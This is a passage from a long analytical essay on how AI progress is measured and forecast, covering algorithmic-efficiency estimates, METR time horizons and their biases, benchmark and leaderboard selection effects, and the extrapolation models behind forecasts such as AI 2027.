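A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. The direct measurements are still good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew within the range tested, but they are much weaker evidence about the exact size of that advantage in 2023.

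### The choice of baseline

When gains depend on scale, efficiency can appear to rise even if nobody invents anything. Suppose a Transformer is 10 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 100 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A developer who trained the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year would show a tenfold efficiency gain over seven years, or about 39% a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a similar example to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly a product of the method. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and better balancing of model size and data, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018.

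The apparent rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. The first rate is relevant to how far the field has come since LSTMs, and the second to whether this year's method is better than last year's.

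Measured efficiency gains are slower when compute is held fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. At the growing scale of notable models, efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10^18 operations, it doubled about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the Transformer. The slower rate is more relevant to forecasts in which AI systems improve their own methods without more compute.

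The 13-month figure could change, because mixture-of-experts models may not have a constant twofold advantage. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both the gain grew with scale. If the advantage grows with scale, even the comparison with ordinary Transformers would show some growth from scale alone.

A fixed old target has the opposite problem from a growing frontier. As methods improve, matching AlexNet takes less compute, so the comparison shifts to smaller training runs, where methods that help only at large scale contribute little. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress in language models may have been only about 20-fold at 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of hardware that doubles every two years. A university with a small computing budget may therefore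 have benefited much less from new algorithms than the usual figures suggest.

### Newer estimates

Estimates based on recent models are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests into one scale of capability, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its main method put efficiency gains at about 6-fold a year, while a simpler regression gave 20-fold. Matching individual models gave a central estimate of 10-fold, with results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

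These figures come from Anson Ho's summary in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho, who co-wrote both the 2024 and 2025 studies, called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to the 2024 study. A recalculation with updated data had already widened that study's 95% interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. Ho's best guess for all training methods was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

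Comparing pairs of recent models with similar performance can produce absurd rates of efficiency gain. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month for a year, the annual gain would be a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The two companies may have had different methods all along, the kind of hidden difference that Whitfill described.

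Using the smallest model to reach a given score as a measure of algorithmic efficiency can also mislead. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a guessing-adjusted score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, but nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Efficiency varies widely across hundreds of models, so a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme one.

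Some of these small models also learned from the outputs of larger ones, a process called distillation. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. The usual figures exclude the compute used to train the larger model, even though the small one could not have been made without it.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better training recipes. They chose one public recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, far below the 44-fold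 product of the separate gains.

The data result depends heavily on which tests are used. The Pile dataset did worse than an older one, possibly because it contains a lot of code, patents and scientific papers, which may not help with everyday multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

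| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching one image classifier | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Published language models | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Test scores, with developer effects removed | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Combined test scores | 6- to 20-fold |
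| Patel and Han | Small experiments with recipes and data | 1.57-fold |

The rows cover different periods and measures, so an average of them would mean very little. The two lowest rates for language models come from experiments. Selection may not explain why these rates are lower, because the experiments also left out some of the most important recent methods, including training models to reason at length before they answer.

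### What experiments and published models can show

In an experiment, researchers can change one method and keep everything else the same. Published models rarely allow such a comparison, because developers usually adopt better methods and larger training runs together. Ho and colleagues tried equations in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted unseen results almost as well as their preferred equation, so their data could not clearly show whether gains depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues could test this directly, but only in small models.

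Experiments have selection problems too. Researchers can test only the methods they know about, and papers mostly describe methods that worked. Experiments therefore omit companies' secret methods, even though these affect the scores of published models. A study of training compute can also miss innovations that make large runs possible without reducing the compute that small ones need. Patel and Han think many model improvements helped mainly by making large runs possible.

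Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed a developer's compute without changing its methods. A late delivery of chips might qualify, unless the developer responded by working harder on efficiency. Repeating the LSTM comparison at a larger scale, 10^20 operations, would address a different weakness by shortening the extrapolation to 2023 models from about five orders of magnitude to two.

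## Measuring growth in AI capability

The slope of an AI capability curve depends on which tasks researchers test, which models they plot and which results they report. The best-known curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

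### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks as quickly as they can. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these professionals as software, machine learning and cybersecurity specialists with about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful participants' times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

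Each model then makes several attempts at every task, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is h·(1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

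METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the threshold affects the height of the curve much more than its slope. Even among tasks near the 50% horizon, a model's chance of success varies widely. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest.

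METR's original suite had 170 tasks. According to Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, 66 of them take a person a few seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours by November 2026. Those two figures alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, though the later one comes from new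 and harder tasks.

### A few tasks and a few people

Estimates for the strongest models depend on very few tasks. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of AI research problems.

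The logistic curve used to estimate time horizons can also produce odd results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 9 if the model is counted as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though this improves its record. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few real failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. The same analysis still found that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

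Witkin mainly objects to METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. METR found most of its testers through its staff's professional networks, had about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed. When outsiders and METR's engineers both worked on problems from METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. METR accepts that its times are too long for experts who know the project. It says a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

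If every time were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be too long by that factor but the doubling time would be correct. Witkin argues that the error probably grows with task length, because expertise saves more time on a long task than on a short one. Suppose the expert's time is c·t^γ, where c and γ are constants. The growth rate is then multiplied by γ, and the doubling time is divided by it. If an expert is no faster than METR's testers on a one-minute task but ten times faster on an eight-hour one, then

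γ = ln 48 / ln 480 ≈ 0.63

and a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 5.7. That is a large correction, but it still leaves growth of more than fourfold a year.

The bias could also make METR's curve understate progress. If METR gave harder tasks to better people, the long tasks would be harder than their recorded times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) could not test whether this happened. It reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, for example, raised them by 28–47%.

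Equal proportional increases in how long tasks take people may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models could manage 30-second tasks in late 2022 and had passed through the 2-to-30-minute range by early 2025. This could have made growth in those years look too fast, but it can't explain the faster growth since then.

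### Tasks that a computer can mark

METR's original tasks were self-contained, and a program could mark the answers. Kwa and colleagues noted that, unlike ordinary work, the tasks rarely punished a single mistake, involved no other people or AI agents, and took place in settings that changed only when the model changed them. They also rated each task for what they called messiness. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. It would have better conveyed how useful the models were, but it is less informative about the trend, because Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on the messier and tidier halves.

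Automatic marking may bias the slope more now, because developers also use it in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training adjusts the model according to which attempts succeed, which is much easier when a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check. A test-maker who wants cheap, objective scores will tend to choose the tasks that developers can train for most easily.

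In 2025, METR compared time horizons across domains and found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both horizons doubled every four months, a 100-fold gap would put computer use about 27 months behind software. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The comparison is good evidence against the claim that exponential progress is peculiar to software. It does less to address the objection about automatic scoring, since most of the other tests also had answers that a program could check.

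METR had already found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. For its November 2026 update, it tested work that is hard to score automatically by asking models to design new AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models scored arguments worse than people did. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks. So the abilities that automatic tests miss are weaker but improving, and nobody yet has a long enough series to say whether they are improving as fast as the abilities those tests measure.

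Some critics prefer data from real use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizons that he had extrapolated from another capability index. By his figures, the internal horizons at 80% reliability were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

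Anyone planning to hand real projects to an AI model should take a gap that large seriously. But work inside a company is also a selected sample, because employees choose what to delegate. As models improve, employees will probably delegate harder and vaguer jobs, so the success rate could stay flat even if the models got much better. Similarly, a surgeon who becomes famous may have more patients die because she now receives the most difficult cases.

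### How benchmarks enter and leave the charts

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare models. Its makers exclude tasks that models have already mastered, because a test of them wouldn't be worth building, and tasks whose answers experts can't agree on, because they would be too hard to score.

Some benchmark makers go further and remove every question that current models can answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult academic questions, screened candidate questions against leading models in this way. This screening can make scores rise later even if models don't improve. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the makers keep the roughly 500 that it gets wrong. Its score on the finished test is 0%. If the same model takes the test again, it will get about 250 questions right and score 50% without having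 improved. Real models answer more consistently, so the effect is smaller, but the first few points gained on a new benchmark may still come partly from the screening.

A new test usually becomes well known once scores start to rise. If every model scores zero on a benchmark for three years, companies have no progress to announce and a chart of the scores is uninteresting. Becoming well known also causes problems, because developers then have a reason to train for the test. The journalist Derek Thompson says that a chart which becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision".

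When scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, the test stops distinguishing between models and researchers replace it. A chart that shows only the benchmarks in current use therefore consists mostly of tests on which scores are still rising. It leaves out those that models mastered years ago and those on which they never made progress. Almost any collection assembled this way will show rapid progress, even in a decade when progress is slow. In such a decade, however, tests would last longer before researchers replaced them, so how long benchmarks stay in use may be a better guide to the pace of progress than how steep their curves look.

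METR's suite has been through much of this cycle. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November it had built harder tasks. This was the right decision, but the latest part of the curve now rests on different tasks from the earlier part, and the measured slope depends on how well the two sets match.

### Linking many benchmarks

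The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to avoid starting again whenever a benchmark wears out. It places models and tests on one scale, using the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues also used to estimate algorithmic efficiency:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when C equals D.

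Models that have taken more than one test make it possible to put the tests on a common scale. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 1, a new one has a difficulty of 3, and α is 2 for both. A model with a capability of 2 would score 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one. Its two scores show how much harder the new test is, so researchers can compare an early model that took only the old test with a recent one that took only the new test.

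The original analysis combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It excluded models with three results or fewer, because they do little to link the tests. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A unit of capability means little by itself, so Ho, Denain and colleagues converted it into METR's measure:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

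Growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year, doubling it about every four months. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. For individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. This agreement is reassuring about the statistics, but it isn't strong evidence about abilities that neither METR nor the benchmarks measure.

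Linking solves the problem of the ceiling, because hard tests take over when easy ones are exhausted. Several selections survive it:

- An ability that nobody has turned into a benchmark has no effect on the index. If the 38 tests contain too much coding and too little negotiation, so does the scale.
- Only about 19% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score. Some came from Epoch AI's own tests, but others came from outside sources, where developers may have chosen which results to publish.
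- The newest benchmarks have few high scores so far. Ho, Denain and colleagues think that their method therefore overestimates how hard these tests are.
- The trend follows only models that were the best at release, so it is a record series.

A single number also hides differences between developers. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding test but worse on GeoBench, an image-based test on which Gemini models did better than predicted. If the index had included more tests like GeoBench, Google's models would have scored higher and Anthropic's lower.

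*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where every step is the same increase in temperature. On Epoch AI's scale, the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 2 to 3 only in the sense that the S-shaped formula treats them alike. The index can show that one model is better than another, and that a trend has become steeper or flatter than it was. It can't show whether AI is improving "exponentially", because a different and equally reasonable scale could turn the same straight line into a curve.

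### Projects from paid work

A benchmark based on paid jobs avoids some of these problems. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collected 240 projects from 23 of the categories that the freelancing site Upwork uses, including architecture, animation, video editing and data analysis. Freelancers supplied projects they had already completed, with the client's instructions, the input files and the finished work. People judged whether an AI agent's version was at least as good as the professional's.

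When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%. This is some of the best evidence that progress is not confined to work a program can grade, because the projects cover many fields, took professionals a median of about 11 hours, and were judged by humans.

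The projects are still a selected sample of paid work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team. Freelancers also couldn't supply finished versions of projects that clients cancelled because nobody could agree on their purpose. The index therefore covers well-described jobs that at least one person was able to finish, and 41% of those is a much smaller share of all remote work.

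The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% also tracks only the best model at each point in time. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each had a success rate of about 21%, so a business using either model would have succeeded about half as often as with the best model.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two best models on Epoch AI's capability index, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One research group's tasks are a narrow sample, chosen by people who knew exactly what they wanted, but the same is true of the tasks in most jobs. The result is a useful warning against treating a high index score as a job qualification.

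### Which models appear on the curve

METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Its staff have limited time and give priority to models that matter for their work on risk. Its spring 2026 list omitted Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. When METR moved to its larger suite, it also skipped some older models that had been far from the frontier at release, because they were unlikely to change the trend. That is sensible if the trend is meant to describe the best models, but the chart can't then show how quickly typical ones improve.

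Companies use their newest AI models internally before releasing them, so a curve of public models lags the true frontier. A constant delay doesn't change the curve's slope. But if the delay grows from two months to six over two years, the public curve shows only 20 months of progress over 24 months, and the growth rate looks 17% too low. If a company instead shortens its delay, its public models will appear to improve faster than its internal ones did.

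Developers sometimes publish data on internal systems, and analysts have to decide whether to include it in their trend estimates. OpenAI released figures for 13 models showing how well each predicted text from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. They plotted OpenAI's unreleased model but left it out of the fitted line. This was cautious, because an unreleased model has no release date, which makes its horizontal position partly arbitrary, and a point at the end of a short series strongly affects the slope.

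Outsiders can seldom check such choices. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The assessment did include a graph of Anthropic's models on a capability index, which a LessWrong user redrew in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) with only public models, with only the Opus series, and with whichever series was the largest at the time. In one version, the points fitted quite well to a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The redrawn graphs don't contradict METR's argument that a jump alone could not explain the data, but they show that the size of the acceleration depends on whether one treats the Mythos models as a continuation of the old series.

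### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also improve its place on a chart by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. The clearest example is Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and 243 models, and found that the site had let a few companies test many versions privately without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

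The benefit of picking the highest-scoring version depends on why the scores differ. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer will be rated about 20 points above its true level. On the Elo scale used in chess, that would make a model that is even with a rival appear to win 53% of the time. New votes would remove this advantage. But if the versions' true levels also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer will be rated about 28 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be real.

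LMArena, which runs the site, gave much the same defence. It said that private testing helps companies find the version people prefer, that a company which runs more tests isn't treating others unfairly, and that the leaderboard shows only the version a company releases. The argument is sound when the published score comes from fresh votes on the same model. It failed for Llama 4, because Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation on the leaderboard, not the one people could download.

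For a progress curve, a change in the number of versions tested matters more than whether the contest is fair. If companies tested one version in 2023 and 27 in 2025, part of the rise in scores would come from the extra tests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company with more data could therefore climb the leaderboard partly by fitting its models to what voters ask and like.

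The site had also quietly withdrawn 205 of the 243 models, though its official list of retired models included only 47. A rating depends on chains of contests between models, so removing many models makes comparisons between old and new ones less reliable.

Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how often its own model appeared. They disclosed this, and it is a reason to read their proposals with some care, but the 27 private versions are a matter of record. Their main proposal was that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, so that an analyst could see the number of attempts behind each record.

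### Counting the attempts behind a result

The same information is missing from most announcements of what AI has achieved. A model that solves a given problem 2% of the time will solve it at least once in 100 attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

A headline about the solution would be true, but someone who can afford only one attempt should expect to fail.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check. These are major results regardless of how many other problems the model failed to solve, because those failures don't make a proof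 less useful to mathematicians.

To calculate how often the model succeeds, we need the number of problems it tried as well as the list of results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* gives that number as about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. The model produced something worth posting on 372 of them, or about 9%. The share it solved outright must be lower, since the 372 include problems on which it only made progress.

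Even the 9% success rate applies only to the 4,000 problems attempted. If OpenAI picked problems that looked approachable, the model would do worse on a random sample of open problems, and if it picked famous ones, the model might do better. A later release with 1,000 solved problems would also be hard to interpret without the number attempted, because the result could come from a much better model or from a similar one that tried 11,000 problems.

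## Turning a curve into a forecast

Even with a complete list of models, attempts and failures, a forecaster must choose which years of data to use and what kind of curve to extend. Either choice can shift the forecast by years.

### Choosing a period and a shape

Suppose a measure of progress takes the values 4, 8, 8, 16, 16, 32, 128 and 256 in eight successive years. If we fit a straight line to the logarithms, the growth rate we get depends on the starting year.

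| First year used | Doubling time | Projected growth over the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 months | 17-fold |
| 3 | 12 months | 32-fold |
| 5 | 8.6 months | 128-fold |
| 6 | 8 months | 181-fold |

The fourfold rise between years six and seven affects a short series more than a long one. If the underlying rate never changed, the first row is the best guess, because extra years average out good and bad luck. If a new method arrived in year six, the early data come from a process that has ended. A forecaster can't tell which is true from the eight numbers alone. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, errors kept shrinking as the history used for each forecast grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, so a long history is a sensible default. A forecaster who has reason to think the rate has changed can still show the results for several starting years.

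The shape of the curve is even harder to choose, because very different curves look alike at first. The table below compares three that start at 1 and reach 2 in about six months. The S-shaped (logistic) curve has a ceiling of 100, and its growth rate is proportional to the room left below the ceiling. The exponential keeps doubling every six months. On the third curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

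| Months | S-shaped | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 18 | 7.6 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 36 | 40 | 64 | 415 |
| 60 | 92 | 1,024 | Infinite |

After 18 months, the highest value is less than 40% above the lowest. Estimates of AI time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so forecasters could not yet tell the three curves apart, and by the time they could, the forecast would be of little use.

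### How forecast errors grow

An ordinary trend line treats each year's deviation as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, in which deviations last:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K, the yearly volatility. If a shortage raises the price by 20% one year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

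To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest cost and add τ times the estimated drift. The estimate from the last m yearly changes is

μ̂ = (y_t − y_(t−m))/m

so it depends only on the first and last costs in the period. An analyst who stops the series after an unusually good year therefore gets a drift that is too fast, and also starts the forecast from a cost that is too low.

The expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

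Ξ(τ) = ((m − 1)/(m − 3))·(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. The fraction in front accounts for estimating the volatility from only a few changes.

With m = 5 and τ = 5, Ξ is (4/2) × (5 + 25/5) = 20. The typical error is therefore √20, or about 4.5, times the yearly volatility. If costs normally deviate from their trend by about 10% a year, a five-year forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6.

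| Years ahead | Typical error, 5 yearly changes | Typical error, 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × volatility | 1.1 × volatility |
| 5 | 4.5 × volatility | 2.8 × volatility |
| 20 | 14 × volatility | 7.2 × volatility |

The formula assumes that nobody looked at the data before choosing the period. It doesn't correct for an analyst trying several starting years and keeping the most striking result.

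Farmer and Lafond tested the method with every forecast their 53 technologies allowed, using five yearly changes each time. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 looked no more than 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The reason seems to be that shocks tend to persist, so that a bad year often precedes another bad one. They added this to the model:

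y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θ·v_(t−1)

where v_t is a new shock and θ is the share of it that carries over into the next year's change. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well. They had chosen that value to match the errors, however, and the average of their estimates for individual technologies was only about 0.25. Beyond 11 years there was also some evidence that progress was slightly slower than the forecasts.

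Nagy and colleagues ran a similar test of six formulas for predicting costs. One that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that the researchers dropped it. Among the other five, errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

### What hindcasts on successful technologies leave out

Farmer and Lafond used the random walk to calculate a probability of about 5% that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. This is a reasonable figure for a technology with 33 years of falling prices. It would be a poor guide to the risk that a new technology stalls, because Farmer and Lafond had dropped the 13 technologies whose complete records showed no clear improvement.

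Suppose the costs of 100 new technologies all fall by 10% a year for five years, and 30 of the technologies then stall. If 20 of those 30 end up with records too weak to pass the test for improvement, the hindcasts will cover 80 technologies, of which 10 stalled. The risk of stalling will appear to be 12.5%, when it was really 30%. Making more hindcasts from the same 80 technologies would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Estimating the true risk requires a list of technologies drawn up at year five, before anyone knew which would keep improving.

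### From a growth rate to a date

If a quantity doubles every T months, the time it takes to reach a target is

months = T × log2(target / current value)

The longest AI time horizon was 27 hours in November 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so a one-month horizon is log2(167/27), or about 2.6, doublings away. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, those doublings take about 9.5 months, which gives a forecast of September 2027. At the older doubling time of seven months, they take about 18 months, which gives June 2028.

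The two forecasts differ more for more distant targets. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, which would take 22 months at the faster rate and 43 at the slower. An error in the starting value has a more limited effect. If the true horizon today were 13.5 hours, every target would be one doubling further away.

The required reliability can matter more than either. These horizons are for 50% reliability. If the 80% horizon is a tenth as long, a forecaster who needs 80% reliability must add 3.3 doublings. At the faster rate, that adds a year, which is more than the difference between the two forecasts for a working month.

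### Forecasts based on effective compute

Other forecasts extend effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and some ability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and reaches the target in 1.8 years. If efficiency really grows threefold a year, reaching the target takes 2.6 years.

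Overestimating efficiency gains may not distort the forecast if the forecaster also used past growth in effective compute to set the target. If an ability is three years away at the current pace, the overestimate raises both the measured past growth and the amount still needed in the same proportion, so the forecast is still three years.

The mistake reappears if growth in compute changes. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for 59% (ln 10/ln 50) of growth in effective compute under the tenfold estimate and 41% under the threefold estimate. If training compute stopped growing, the three-year wait would become 5.1 years under the tenfold estimate and 7.4 years under the threefold estimate. An inflated efficiency estimate therefore causes the largest errors in forecasts of what happens when chips, power or money run short.

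### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. One of its supporting models extrapolated METR's time horizons to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do all the coding work of a leading company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters disagreed about how long a time horizon such an AI would need. One chose a horizon of a month and a half, and another, Eli Lifland, chose ten years.

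They gave a weight of about 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes, at 80% reliability, and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this happens whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and its median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

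*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time, because doublings get easier as the AI becomes more capable, not as time passes. This answers the nanosecond example but doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 2% or 20%.

The forecasters gave two reasons for expecting some acceleration. First, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and an exponential never reaches infinity. Second, long tasks depend heavily on planning and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over between long tasks better than specialised knowledge does. titotal doubted the second reason, since AI models learn from examples and far fewer tutorials exist for year-long projects than for week-long ones. Even if the first reason is correct, growth could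 stay close to exponential for years and accelerate only near the end. The forecasters thought this possible but unlikely, and said they should have given acceleration more weight. Lifland also estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without checking what his estimates implied for the curve. The estimates suggested that the curve rose too fast at short horizons relative to long ones.

METR's 11 data points could not determine which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. The two fitted about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other reached only a few months. Six curves with different assumptions about shape and period gave arrival dates for superhuman coders ranging from within a year to never. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit well on their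 own blog.

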